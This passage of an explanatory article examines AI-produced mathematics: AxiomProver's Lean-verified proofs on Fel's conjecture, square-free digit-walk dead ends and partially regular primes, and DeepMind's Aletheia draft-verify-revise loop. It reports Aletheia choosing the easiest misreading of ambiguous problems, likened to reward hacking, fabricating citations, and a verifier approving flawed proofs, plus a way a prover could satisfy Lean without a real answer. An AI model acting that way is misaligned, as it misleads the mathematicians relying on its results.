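Kₚ = p! · (the coefficient of tᵖ⁺¹ in B(t) + the coefficient of tᵖ in A(t)Φ(eᵗ)).

The part with B(t) is 2ᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1) · Tₚ₊₁(δ), because p!/(p + 1)! = 1/(p + 1). The part with A(t)Φ(eᵗ) is the sum in Fel's formula, because multiplying two exponential generating functions produces binomial coefficients. This proves the conjecture for every p.

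For 3 and 5, the table gives K₁. The coefficient of t in (1 + 4t + …)(4 + 14t + …) is 14 + 16 = 30, and the coefficient of t² in B(t) is 7.5, so K₁ = 30 + 7.5 = 37.5. The same equation yields Fel's earlier theorem. The bracket contains no power of t below tᵐ⁻¹, so C₁ to Cₘ₋₂ are 0, and the leading 1 of B(t) gives the value of Cₘ₋₁.

After the substitution z = eᵗ, only about a page of algebra remains, and exponential generating functions are a standard tool in undergraduate combinatorics, though the simplicity is easier to see in hindsight. The Lean version takes more work because it needs separate lemmas about series expansions, products and coefficients. Chen and colleagues streamlined the argument for human readers.

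The proof does not need to construct the syzygies, because Chen and colleagues define Cₙ directly from the coefficients of Q, a definition they call "somewhat ad hoc". This does not change the value of Cₙ, because when the same degree occurs at two neighbouring levels, its terms cancel in both Q and Cₙ. The proof does not re-derive the older result that the exponents in Q are degrees of syzygies.

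The preprint's human-written prose contains two slips. Its initial definition of Cₙ has the opposite sign from the one in the proof, and its formula for K₃ divides one term by 12 where Fel divides by 4. The example of 3 and 5 shows that Fel is right, because K₃ should be 15⁴/20 = 2,531.25 and the misprinted formula gives about 2,004. Neither slip affects the general formula or its proof.

The *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* has since published the paper. The journal version, by Chen and colleagues, lists only the five of the preprint's 21 authors who were marked there as mathematical contributors. Ono told Axios that, to Axiom's knowledge, no one had previously brought papers paired with machine-made Lean proofs to journals in such an explicit way. The Lean files now use a newer version of the language, and the *FelConjecture* (2026) entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, dates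 that release to 11 September.

### The choice of problem and the link to Ramanujan

Axiom wanted an open problem that was close to existing theory and rigid enough that a neat formula ought to exist. Fel had already proposed one. The proof also had to be feasible with Mathlib as it stood.

Ken Ono, one of Axiom's mathematicians, also knew the problem well. Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono (2025) had proved two other conjectures of Fel's about the polynomials Tₙ in *Quasimodular forms arising from Jacobi's theta function and special symmetric polynomials*. One is that, after a change of signs, they are the polynomials that appear in formulas for the number of ways to pay an amount with given coins. The other is a formula for the odd-numbered Tₙ in terms of the even-numbered ones, with coefficients from the tangent series. The paper also restates the formula for Kₚ as a conjecture. When Axiom picked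 that conjecture, it was the remaining piece of a subject Ono had just worked on with Fel.

Those two proofs go through the work of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. In the "lost notebook", which dates from around 1920, Ramanujan studied the series

U₂ₙ(q) = (1²ⁿ⁺¹ − 3²ⁿ⁺¹q + 5²ⁿ⁺¹q³ − 7²ⁿ⁺¹q⁶ + …) / (1 − 3q + 5q³ − 7q⁶ + …).

One can write each of them as a polynomial in the Eisenstein series E₂, E₄, E₆ and so on, which are basic objects in the theory of modular forms. Amdeberhan and colleagues combine Ramanujan's series with another classical one, θ(q), to build a new sequence Yₙ(q). Its third member is

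Y₂ = (3θ⁴ + E₂)/12.

Replacing θ² with σ₁ and E₂ with σ₂ in this expression gives (3σ₁² + σ₂)/12, which is T₂. Amdeberhan and colleagues prove that the same substitution turns every Yₙ into Tₙ.

AxiomProver's proof uses none of this history. Chen and colleagues include it as background and state that the proof does not need it. Yet Axiom introduced the result as a solution that "offers an unexpected connection" to identities in Ramanujan's notebook. Three people had found that connection the year before, and it concerns the polynomials in the formula rather than AxiomProver's proof. Axiom's phrase "generator-independent" is also imprecise. The formula has the same shape for every semigroup, but σₖ and δₖ are calculated from the generators.

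### The argument over "theory-building"

In WIRED's report, Scott Kominers, a professor at Harvard Business School, praised the elegance of the mathematics. On 7 February, in the Lean community chat thread *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, Nguyễn (2026) asked whether the result was really a big deal. Thomas Browning replied that it was interesting to see AI tackle published conjectures, but he thought the announcement was "slightly overhyped" because this conjecture came from a recent paper that had attracted little attention.

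Most of the disagreement was about Axiom's use of the term "theory-building" to describe the result in its announcement on X. The mathematician Timothy Chow traced the term to an essay by Timothy Gowers, which distinguishes mathematicians who mainly solve problems from those who mainly build theories. Chow thought Axiom was contrasting Fel's conjecture with the Erdős problems, and objected that a conjecture's subject area does not determine whether its solution builds theory. In Chow's view, an AI system would clearly be building theory if it invented a concept that rewrote the foundations of a field, as Alexander Grothendieck's schemes did for algebraic geometry.

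In partial defence of Axiom, Chow suggested that the proof might have needed fluent use of a wider range of concepts and earlier results than the Erdős solutions did, which would be a sign of progress even if the problem was no harder. Chow did not know whether this was true. The published argument gives the suggestion little support, because the proof relies on one substitution and on series that many students learn to handle.

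Adam Topaz at first called the work "very very very far" from theory-building, but he had been looking at the code for a different Axiom paper. The correct files are less elementary because they use Mathlib's material on Bernoulli numbers, which arise from the factor t/(eᵗ − 1). Topaz then found the proof "pretty impressive" for an AI system. But the objection to the phrase "theory-building" does not depend on which files he read. As Kevin Buzzard put it in Nguyễn's thread, AxiomProver solved a problem so that Fel could build a theory. Fel had defined Kₚ, introduced the polynomials and guessed the formula, and AxiomProver supplied the missing proof.

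Buzzard also warned against calling the conjecture easy just because its proof is short, and suggested that anyone who thought it was easy should try to prove it without looking at the proof. Fel, an expert on these objects, had worked out seven cases but still left the general formula as a conjecture.

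## The density of dead ends and the partial regularity of primes

For Fel's conjecture AxiomProver started from a known formula, but in the dead-ends problem it had to find one.

### Walks through the square-free numbers

A whole number is square-free if no perfect square above 1 divides it. So 51 = 3 · 17 is square-free, while 56 is not, because 4 divides it. A square-free digit walk starts at a square-free number and adds one digit at a time on the right, keeping every number square-free. From 5, a walk can go to 51 but not to 56. From 51, it can go to 519 = 3 · 173 but not to 513 = 27 · 19, which is divisible by 9. A dead end is a square-free number from which no walk can continue, because adding any of the ten digits gives a number that is not square-free.

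Miller, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Walking to Infinity Along Some Number Theory sequences*, the preprint of the paper that the journal *Integers* published in 2024, conjectured that some such walk goes on forever. They had no proof, so they turned to a random model. About 6/π², or 60.8%, of all whole numbers are square-free. The model gives each of the ten extensions this chance of being square-free, independently of the others. All ten then fail with probability

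(1 − 6/π²)¹⁰ ≈ 8.58 × 10⁻⁵.

The model also gives a probability of about 8.60 × 10⁻⁵ that every walk from a square-free starting number eventually ends. This is only slightly higher than the probability of being stuck at the first step, so starting numbers that are themselves dead ends account for almost all of it.

A dead end must itself be square-free, so Chen and colleagues multiply the first figure by 6/π² and get a predicted density of 5.218 × 10⁻⁵, or one dead end in about 19,000 numbers. The true density is about 1.317 × 10⁻⁹, or one in about 760 million, so the prediction is too high by a factor of roughly 40,000.

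### Why the model fails

The ten numbers 10N, 10N + 1, …, 10N + 9 are consecutive, and the multiples of a given square are evenly spaced, so whether the square divides one of the ten numbers affects whether it divides the others.

If a square-free number N is not divisible by 2 or 5, then appending a 0 gives 10N, which is also square-free, so N is not a dead end. This rules out five in nine square-free numbers.

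For the rest, one can count how many digits each prime square can block:

- The square 4 blocks the digits 0, 4 and 8 if N is even, and only 2 and 6 if N is odd. It never blocks an odd digit.
- The square 9 blocks exactly one digit. It could block two only if 9 divided N.
- The square 25 blocks at most one digit.
- Each larger prime square (49, 121, 169 and so on) also blocks at most one, because its multiples are more than nine apart.

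So 4, 9 and 25 together block at most five digits, and each of the others needs a different prime square from 49 upwards. Miller and colleagues give the dead end 231546210170694222, which uses exactly this minimum:

| Square | Digits it blocks |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 0, 4, 8 |
| 9 | 6 |
| 25 | 5 |
| 49 | 3 |
| 121 | 1 |
| 169 | 7 |
| 289 | 9 |
| 361 | 2 |

A rough estimate of how often this pattern occurs comes close to the true density of dead ends. The number N must be even but not divisible by 4 (probability 1/4), the square 25 must block the digit 5 (1/5), and 9 must block a digit that nothing else has blocked (5/9). Together these have probability 1/36. Five different larger primes must then block the five remaining digits. Summing 1/(p²q²r²s²t²) over all ways to assign five such primes to the digits gives about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying this by 1/36 gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, so this one pattern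 accounts for most dead ends.

Miller and colleagues describe their model as a toy that wrongly treats the digits as independent, and they observe that real walks use odd digits much more often than even ones. They used the model to judge whether infinite walks exist, not to estimate how common dead ends are. The correction strengthens their case on infinite walks, because it makes dead ends, the main obstacle to such walks in the model, far rarer.

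### The exact formula

AxiomProver's task covered every base b, not just base 10. In base b there are b possible digits, and N is a dead end if it is square-free and none of bN, bN + 1, …, bN + b − 1 is. The definition is short in Lean, again in a simplified version:

```lean
import Mathlib

def DeadEnd (b N : ℕ) : Prop :=
  Squarefree N ∧ ∀ d < b, ¬ Squarefree (b * N + d)
```

When a question asks for a value, such as the density of these numbers, a system could satisfy Lean's kernel without finding that value by defining "the answer" as the limit in question and proving that the limit exists. A reader therefore has to check that the formal statement contains an explicit formula. Chen and colleagues note that AxiomProver's does.

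The derivation uses inclusion–exclusion, a way of counting the things that have none of several properties. It starts with all square-free N, subtracts for each digit d those for which bN + d is also square-free, adds back for each pair of digits those for which both extensions are square-free, and so on. For a set S of digits, let C(S) be the density of the N for which N and bN + d, for every d in S, are all square-free. The density of dead ends is the sum of C(S) over all sets S, with a plus sign if S has an even number of digits and a minus sign otherwise.

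Each C(S) is a product with one factor for every prime p:

C(S) = the product of 1 − ν/p² over all primes p

Here ν, which depends on p and S, is the number of forbidden remainders, meaning remainders of N on division by p² for which p² divides N or one of the numbers bN + d with d in S. For any finite list of primes, the factors can be multiplied because, by the Chinese remainder theorem, each combination of remainders modulo the different prime squares occurs equally often. Primes above some bound z can rule out only a small share of the remaining N. In base 10, at most eleven numbers must be square-free, and the sum of 1/p² over all primes above z is less than 1/z, so the share is at most about 11/z, which tends to zero as z grows. Divisibility by the square of one prime is therefore independent of divisibility by the square of another, whereas the random model assumed independence between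 digits.

In base 2 one can do the whole calculation by hand. Let A be the product of 1 − 1/p² over all odd primes, which is 8/π² ≈ 0.8106, and let B be the product of 1 − 2/p² over the same primes, which is about 0.6453. The four sets of digits give these terms:

| Digits in S | Numbers that must be square-free | Sign | C(S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | N | + | (3/4)A |
| 0 | N, 2N | − | (1/2)A |
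| 1 | N, 2N + 1 | − | (3/4)B |
| 0 and 1 | N, 2N, 2N + 1 | + | (1/2)B |

The factors 3/4 and 1/2 belong to the prime 2. If only N and possibly 2N + 1 have to be square-free, the single forbidden remainder modulo 4 is 0. If 2N has to be square-free too, N must be odd, which forbids 0 and 2. Adding the terms with their signs gives

**density of dead ends in base 2 = (A − B)/4 ≈ 0.0413**

The result also makes sense directly. N must be even for 2N to have a square factor, but it cannot be divisible by 4 because it is square-free. One number in four meets both conditions. The difference A − B then corresponds to those where no odd prime square divides N but at least one divides 2N + 1. The smallest example is N = 22, where 2N = 44 is divisible by 4 and 2N + 1 = 45 is divisible by 9.

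Base 10 works the same way, with 1,024 sets of digits. For primes from 7 upwards, the factor depends only on how many nonzero digits S contains, so ten infinite products cover all the sets. The terms almost cancel, leaving only about a billionth, so one has to compute them to many decimal places. Chen and colleagues did this computation separately from the Lean proof, which covers the general formula.

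They also give values for four prime bases. For each base b, the next table lists the independence model's prediction, (6/π²)(1 − 6/π²)ᵇ.

| Base | Predicted density | True density | Predicted ÷ true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.0935 | 0.0413 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.0366 | 0.00945 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.00563 | 0.0000816 | 69 |
| 7 | 0.000866 | 0.00000308 | 280 |
| 10 | 0.0000522 | 0.00000000132 | 40,000 |

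The model works tolerably well in base 2 but gets worse as the number of neighbours grows. Earlier work on long gaps between square-free numbers explains the trend. According to *Density of large holes among power-free lattice points* (2026), Geoffrey Grimmett proved that gaps of length g have a density of roughly e to the power −(6/π²) · g · log g. Under independence, the exponent would be proportional to g alone. The extra factor of log g arises because a longer gap needs more and larger prime squares.

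None of this settles the conjecture about infinite walks, which Chen and colleagues list as open. A density describes all whole numbers, but walks can reach only a sparse subset of them, where dead ends could in principle be much more common. At most eight of the ten digits can be appended to a square-free number to give another square-free number, because at least two always produce a multiple of 4. The reachable share therefore shrinks by at least a fifth with every added digit. Miller and colleagues counted 2,568,499 reachable eight-digit numbers, or 2.9% of all eight-digit numbers.

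### Mirsky's theorem of 1947

The number theorist Kannan Soundararajan told Chen and colleagues about Mirsky's 1947 paper. Mirsky summarised its result two years later in *On the Frequency of Pairs of Square-Free Numbers with a Given Difference*. For any fixed list of distinct shifts k₁, k₂, …, kₛ, the number of n up to x for which n + k₁, n + k₂, …, n + kₛ are all square-free is Ax plus a smaller error, where the constant A is a product over primes. The theorem also covers numbers free of cubes or higher powers.

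In this summary n always has the coefficient 1, while dead ends involve 10n + d, so the theorem must be adapted before it applies. The adaptation is routine because only the count of forbidden remainders changes, and Mirsky mentioned that the method of the 1949 paper also works for pairs of the form q₁n + k₁ and q₂n + k₂. Inclusion–exclusion over the digits then gives the density of dead ends.

Mirsky's error estimate is also much smaller than the one in the 2026 paper. His is of order x^(2/3), up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of x, while Chen and colleagues prove x/√(log x). For x = 10¹², ignoring constants and the slowly growing factor, Mirsky's estimate is about 100 million and theirs is about 190 billion.

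Chen and colleagues explain that they relied on the 2024 paper for the status of the question. That paper does not cite Mirsky, whose work, they write, "seems to have been forgotten". Mosahab, Boyyakar and colleagues (2026), who include Steven Miller, also call it "seemingly-forgotten" in *On Digit-Appending Walks Along Linear Recurrences*. But specialists in square-free numbers still knew Mirsky's work. *Ergodic Properties of Square-Free Numbers* (2011) derives its formulas directly from his, and *Density of large holes among power-free lattice points* describes how Hall, Tsang and Grimmett developed the subject further. The people who studied digit walks had not connected their question with that literature. Similar oversights turned up among the Erdős problems.

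Axiom's correction was clear. Chen and colleagues added a notice before the introduction, credited Soundararajan, repeated the notice alongside the Lean files, and decided not to submit the paper to a journal.

It is hard to judge how far AxiomProver's formula counts as a discovery. The method is standard and had been in use for decades, and the training data of the language models behind AxiomProver may well have included it. The run is better evidence that AxiomProver can carry a known technique through to a complete formal proof than that it can find a new technique. The proof includes the awkward cases of primes that divide the base.

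### Regular primes and the restricted range

The fourth paper concerns the Bernoulli numbers, which are the coefficients Bₙ in the series

t/(eᵗ − 1) = B₀ + B₁t + B₂t²/2! + B₃t³/3! + …

This is the same function that appeared in the proof of Fel's conjecture. After B₁, the Bernoulli numbers with an odd index are all zero, and those with an even index begin with B₂ = 1/6, B₄ = −1/30, B₆ = 1/42, B₈ = −1/30, B₁₀ = 5/66 and B₁₂ = −691/2730.

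An odd prime p is regular if it divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃. Ernst Kummer introduced the idea in the nineteenth century while working on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Kummer proved the theorem for every exponent that is a regular prime. The smallest irregular prime is 37, which divides the numerator of B₃₂. Mathematicians have known since 1915 that there are infinitely many irregular primes, but nobody has proved the same for regular primes, although they seem to be the majority.

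Partial regularity requires much less. One fixes a number α greater than 1/2 and looks only at even indices up to

M(p) = √p/(log p)^α,

where log is the natural logarithm. For a prime near one million and α just above 1/2, the range ends at about 269, while full regularity involves indices up to almost a million. The theorem states that almost all primes are partially regular. "Almost all" means that the share of exceptions among the primes up to X tends to zero as X grows.

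The prime 691 is irregular, because it divides the numerator of B₁₂, but it is partially regular under the restricted range. Since √691 is about 26.3 and the square root of log 691 is about 2.56, the range stops at 10 even with α just above 1/2, and 691 divides none of the numerators up to B₁₀.

For small primes one can find all the exceptions by factoring numerators. With α just above 1/2, no prime up to 3617 has a range beyond B₂₀. These are all the primes up to 3617 that divide one of the numerators from B₂ to B₂₀:

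| Prime | Divides the numerator of | Last Bernoulli number in its range | Partially regular? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | B₁₀ | None | Yes |
| 7 | B₁₄ | None | Yes |
| 283 | B₂₀ | B₆ | Yes |
| 617 | B₂₀ | B₈ | Yes |
| 691 | B₁₂ | B₁₀ | Yes |
| 3617 | B₁₆ | B₂₀ | No |

3617 is the first exception, though this depends on α. A larger α shortens the range, and from about α = 0.63 the range of 3617 no longer reaches B₁₆.

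### Counting the exceptions

The general proof turns this table into an estimate. Let m be √X/(log X)^α, rounded down, and let P be the product of the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, B₂ₘ, ignoring their signs. Apart from a few small primes, the range M(p) grows with p, so every exceptional prime up to X divides one of these numerators and therefore divides P. Leaving aside those small primes, the number of exceptions is at most the number of distinct prime factors of P.

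To bound that number, one needs the size of P. A formula of Euler's gives the size of each Bernoulli number:

|B₂ₖ| = 2 · (2k)! · ζ(2k)/(2π)²ᵏ

Here ζ(2k) is the sum 1 + 1/2²ᵏ + 1/3²ᵏ + …, which is never much larger than 1. The logarithm of |B₂ₖ| therefore grows like 2k log k. The numerator is |B₂ₖ| times the denominator, so the proof also needs a bound on the denominator. This follows from the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which identifies the denominator of B₂ₖ as the product of all primes p for which p − 1 divides 2k. For B₁₂ these primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, whose product is 2,730. Adding the logarithms of all m numerators shows that log P is at most a constant times m² log m.

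A number with many different prime factors has to be large. If it has r of them, it is at least as large as the product of the first r primes, and the logarithm of that product grows like r log r. So P has at most a constant times log P/log log P different prime factors. Since log log P is at least log m when m is large, the factor log m cancels, and the number of exceptions is at most

C · m² ≤ C · X/(log X)^(2α),

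where C is a constant.

By the prime number theorem, there are about X/log X primes up to X. Dividing the bound by this number gives C/(log X)^(2α − 1) as the largest possible share of exceptions. If α is greater than 1/2, the exponent 2α − 1 is positive and the share tends to zero. At α = 1/2, the bound is a constant times the number of primes, which proves nothing unless the constant is below 1.

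The proof therefore needs a careful count of the prime factors. A cruder argument would use only the fact that every prime factor is at least 2, so P has at most log P/log 2 of them. This would leave the factor log m in the bound, and the proof would need α to be greater than 1.

The condition on α comes from the method and probably not from the primes themselves. If p divides a given numerator with probability about 1/p, as one would naively expect, a prime near one million has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an exception. The same reasoning suggests that "almost all" remains true for far longer ranges, but the counting argument does not work for them because P becomes too large.

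### Where the theorem came from and what Lean checked

Chen and colleagues posed this problem themselves. They describe the theorem as new "to the best of our knowledge" and its methods as standard for experts in analytic number theory. Their abstract nevertheless calls the statement given to AxiomProver a "conjecture", and *Primes*, Axiom Math's blog post about the result, calls it "an open problem". The post's subtitle also mentions a 350-year-old question, but this is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor settled in the 1990s and on which the new result has no bearing.

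Partial regularity is connected to current research through the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture. For each prime p, the class group of a certain number system measures how badly unique factorization into primes fails there. Its p-part splits into pieces with odd and even labels, and the conjecture states that all the even pieces vanish, for every p. By a theorem of Herbrand and Ribet, an odd piece vanishes exactly when p does not divide the corresponding Bernoulli numerator. By Leopoldt's reflection principle, if an odd piece vanishes, so does its even partner. Partial regularity therefore implies that, for almost all primes, the even pieces with labels from 2 up to M(p) vanish. This is a small part of the conjecture, which covers even labels up to p − 3.

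Axiom Math asked AxiomProver to prove only the bound on the number of exceptions, not these deeper theorems. People added the consequences for class groups from the published literature. Lean checked the entire proof of the bound, unlike in the Chen–Gendron paper, where part of the conjecture's proof remained in prose.

The Lean file has about 3,500 lines. More than 1,000 of them prove the part of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem that the proof needs, which the written paper only cites. These lines add no new mathematics, but they show that AxiomProver can prove a missing result for itself when the result is of moderate size. They also show why the length of a Lean proof is a poor measure of its originality.

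Axiom ran further experiments in which AxiomProver had extra resources, including a formal development of the prime number theorem that Alex Kontorovich maintains. Chen and colleagues report that the system did not need this development. In one of these runs, AxiomProver found that the constant C can be 10 for every α greater than 1/2, which the authors added to the paper as a remark. In the same run, it derived the necessary fact about Bernoulli numbers without the von Staudt–Clausen theorem.

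Since February, the Lean files have moved to version 4.34.0-rc2 of the language, and Chen and colleagues have added instructions for checking the main proof and the proof for the constant 10 with Comparator, a tool that tests whether a solution proves the original formal statement. Axiom's blog post now links to a journal version of the paper. The dead-ends files still use Lean 4.26.0.

The constant also determines how large X must be before the theorem gives any information about actual primes. For α = 0.6, the share of exceptions is at most about 10/(log X)^0.2. This bound falls below 100% only when log X exceeds 100,000, which means X has more than 43,000 digits.

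## How Aletheia produces and checks proofs

Aletheia writes its proofs in prose, and a language model approves each proof before experts read it. AxiomProver instead writes its proofs in Lean code, which a kernel checks.

### The loop of drafting, checking and revising

Aletheia's verifier judges each solution that its generator drafts. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, show what follows from each possible verdict:

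- If the solution is correct, it becomes the final output.
- If it needs minor fixes, the reviser repairs it and the new version goes back to the verifier.
- If it is critically flawed, the generator starts again.

If a run reaches its preset limit without an approved solution, Aletheia returns nothing. This saves mathematicians from reading proofs that are unlikely to be correct, and Feng and colleagues say it made their collaborations more efficient.

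All three parts call a general-purpose base model, so the verifier is also a language model and can overlook the same things as the generator. Separating the two still helps because the model can often find flaws in a finished solution that it missed while writing it. Feng and colleagues offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. Training may reward a model for guessing when it has no proof, or a long chain of reasoning may act as misleading context and raise the probability that the model assigns to a wrong answer. Outside DeepMind, Huang and Yang had used a similar design in 2025 to bring GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems.

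### Longer computation

Gemini Deep Think explores several ideas in parallel, so its developers can choose how much computation to spend on a problem. They measured how this choice affected scores on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded the proofs. Scores rose as computation grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. The January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the computation that the July 2025 version needed for the same score.

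The second test, FutureMath Basic, is DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises. Deep Think's scores levelled off much lower on this test, which persuaded the team that more computation would not be enough for research. The table combines results from Feng and colleagues with approximate values from Luong and Mirrokni's charts.

| Test | Deep Think's best score, January 2026 | Aletheia's score | Share Aletheia answered | Accuracy on those |
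| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | About 90% | 95.1% | 29 of 30 | 98.3% |
| FutureMath Basic | About 38% | About 46% | Under 60% | Over 82% |

Aletheia had no internet access for the Olympiad problems. The previous best score on them was 65.7%, from July 2025.

Judging from the figures, Aletheia solved about 46 of every hundred PhD-level exercises, got about ten wrong and left the rest unanswered. Roughly one in six of the answers it gave was therefore wrong, which still makes them more reliable than the overall score suggests. Outsiders cannot repeat this test because the exercises are private.

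Feng and colleagues do print one of the exercises. It concerns a model of a magnet in which each of many particles is in one of q states, and a parameter β sets how strongly particles favour agreement. The question asks for the largest β at which an even mix of states still dominates, and the answer is

β = 2(q − 1)/(q − 2) · log(q − 1).

For q = 3 this is about 2.77. At that value, the even mix ties with one that has two thirds of the particles in a single state. Aletheia solved the problem using its search tool, while Deep Think made almost no progress.

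The solution also leaves two steps for the reader to check. It relies on a stability argument from a 2005 paper, and it includes the claim that "one can verify algebraically" that a certain solution is unique, but omits the algebra. The answer is right, but a Lean proof would have had to contain both arguments.

To separate the loop's effect from the base model's, Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think problems that Aletheia had already solved. Deep Think used the same base model and about twice as much computation as Aletheia, but solved only 8 of 13 Erdős problems. It also failed on all three prompts used for the eigenweights paper described below. The choice of problems favours Aletheia, so the comparison shows that the loop helps, but not how much it would help on problems that weren't selected this way.

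### Search and Python

Without web access, the model often invented sources. When asked about a property of a particular knot, one version cited a theorem from a nonexistent paper by Livingston and Naik, with journal, volume and page numbers. Internet access alone did not solve the problem, but extensive training in search and browsing greatly reduced the number of made-up titles and authors.

The errors that remained were harder to spot. In a problem about the divisors of whole numbers, the model cited a "classical result" from a 1976 paper by Galambos. The paper exists but does not contain the result. Checking such a citation means reading the paper. Luong and Mirrokni's claim that search and browsing prevent spurious citations is too strong given these examples.

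Letting the agent run calculations in Python brought only marginal gains. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini was already good at the calculations involved, and that further progress would need more specialised tools.

### Where the loop fails

The verifier has approved many wrong proofs. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 137 of the 200 gradable answers from Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems were fundamentally flawed, although the verifier had approved them all. That run used a November 2025 base model that was substantially weaker than the January one, so the error rate does not apply to later versions, but it does show that the verifier's approval was weak evidence of correctness on hard problems at that stage.

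Another 50 of those answers were valid proofs, but they relied on unintended readings of the problems. When a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to answer the easiest reading, even when an expert would immediately see that it is wrong. Feng and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system meets its objective as written but not as intended. The misreadings were partly due to the set-up, because Aletheia did not have the definitions on the Erdős website, and some terms in the problems have more than one accepted meaning.

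Aletheia also rarely succeeded on research questions. The eigenweights and independent-sets papers came from a wider benchmarking effort in which it made no progress on most of the problems. Its successful proofs were short and elementary by the standards of research papers, and relied more on clever manipulation or wide knowledge of the literature than on new concepts.

### The eigenweights paper

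*Eigenweights for arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality* (Feng, 2026) presents a calculation whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia. The background is Friedrich Hirzebruch's 1958 theorem that certain integrals over a highly symmetric curved space are a fixed multiple of the matching integrals over a simpler companion space. The multiple is essentially a value of an L-function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function.

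Feng, Yun and Zhang (2026), in *Arithmetic volumes of moduli stacks of Shtukas*, prove a similar formula for spaces that number theorists use to study curves over finite fields. Let ζ be the zeta function of such a curve, and let

F(s₁, …, sₙ) = ζ(s₁ + d₁) · ζ(s₂ + d₂) · … · ζ(sₙ + dₙ),

where the whole numbers dᵢ depend on a chosen group of symmetries. In the simplest version, the "arithmetic volume" of the space is a known constant times

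ε₁ · ∂F/∂s₁ + ε₂ · ∂F/∂s₂ + … + εₙ · ∂F/∂sₙ,

evaluated where every sᵢ is 0. The coefficients εᵢ are the eigenweights, so called because they are eigenvalues of a certain linear map. If they are all equal, the sum reduces to an ordinary derivative in one variable. In general they differ, and nobody can use the formula without knowing them.

The eigenweights depend on the group and on a choice called a coweight. Feng, Yun and Zhang had worked them out for the simplest coweights of two families of groups, and for one harder case with a much more complicated answer. They put one family whose answer they knew into an internal DeepMind benchmark. No model could solve it at first, but the model that had won Olympiad gold eventually did. The three mathematicians preferred its proof to their own and used it in their paper.

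They then turned to the general problem. Someone asked Aletheia for the eigenweights of groups of type A, which are essentially groups of invertible matrices. After it answered correctly, that person or a colleague asked for type C and then type D, two families of matrices that preserve extra structure. Aletheia solved these with variants of the first method.

The method comes from algebraic combinatorics, a field that the three authors of the original problem did not know well. It starts with Atiyah–Bott localization, which replaces an integral over a symmetric space by a finite sum over the points that a group of symmetries leaves fixed. On a sphere turning about an axis there are two such points, and a typical sum is

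a³/(a − b) + b³/(b − a) = a² + ab + b².

The denominators cancel, leaving a Schur polynomial, one of a standard family of symmetric polynomials. A formula of Frobenius rewrites Schur polynomials in terms of sums of powers, here as ½(a + b)² + ½(a² + b²). The coefficients come from the characters of symmetric groups, which are numbers describing how permutations act. The Murnaghan–Nakayama rule computes these characters.

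People posed the question, divided it into three types and wrote the paper. Feng and colleagues record all three answers as fully correct, though they were close to the work, since Feng led the Aletheia project and had helped to pose the problem. Feng had submitted the paper to a journal by February, which would bring in outside referees.

The result concerns only minuscule coweights, a restricted class, though the abstract describes it as covering "all classical groups". *Arithmetic volume of Shtukas and Langlands duality* (April 2026) extends the volume formula to arbitrary coweights and describes their eigenweights differently.

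### The independent-sets paper

Aletheia supplied much of the strategy for the next paper, but the rigorous proof came from people. Lee and Seo (2026) study networks of points, some joined by lines, in *Lower bounds for multivariate independence polynomials and their generalisations*. An independent set is a set of points no two of which are joined. Physicists use such sets to model gas molecules that repel each other and so cannot occupy neighbouring places.

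Give each point v a weight λᵥ that is not negative. Let Z be the sum over all independent sets of the product of their weights, with the empty set counting as 1. If dᵥ is the number of neighbours of v, the first theorem states that

**Z is at least the product of (1 + (dᵥ + 1)λᵥ)^(1/(dᵥ + 1)) over all points v.**

For three points in a row with weights 1, 2 and 3, the independent sets are the empty set, the three single points and the pair of end points, so Z = 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10. The bound is √3 · ∛7 · √7, or about 8.77. Sah, Sawhney, Stoner and Zhao had proved the theorem for equal weights.

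For two joined points with weights x and y, the theorem gives 1 + x + y ≥ √((1 + 2x)(1 + 2y)). This holds because the left side is the arithmetic mean of 1 + 2x and 1 + 2y, and the right side is their geometric mean, which is never larger.

The general proof removes one point at a time. An independent set either leaves out a chosen point or contains it and none of its neighbours. Lee and Seo choose a point with the largest number of neighbours, Δ, and apply the theorem to the smaller network that remains. If λ₀ is the weight of the removed point, and its neighbours have weights λᵢ and numbers of neighbours dᵢ, it remains to show that

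A + λ₀ ≥ (1 + (Δ + 1)λ₀)^(1/(Δ + 1)) · B,

where A is the product of (1 + dᵢλᵢ)^(1/dᵢ) over the neighbours, and B is the same product with dᵢ + 1 in place of dᵢ. The inequality between the two means removes λ₀ from the problem. The rest splits into one inequality for each neighbour, which follows from elementary calculus.

Lee and Seo write that Aletheia derived exactly this inequality, and that they combined its proof with correct ones from other models. Feng and colleagues instead credit the inequality to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in one place and to Gemini 3 Deep Think in another. They add that GPT-5 Pro also managed it after some back and forth, so whichever model came first, proving it did not require Aletheia's loop.

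The second theorem was harder. It allows two kinds of molecule, where only molecules of the same kind repel each other. With all weights equal to 1, three points in a row have 17 permitted arrangements, and the theorem's lower bound is about 16.5. Removing a point now leads to an inequality of the form

a₀ + a₁x + a₂y ≥ f(x, y) for all x, y ≥ 0,

where x and y are the removed point's weights for the two kinds, f is a fixed function, and the numbers a₀, a₁ and a₂ depend on all the neighbours together.

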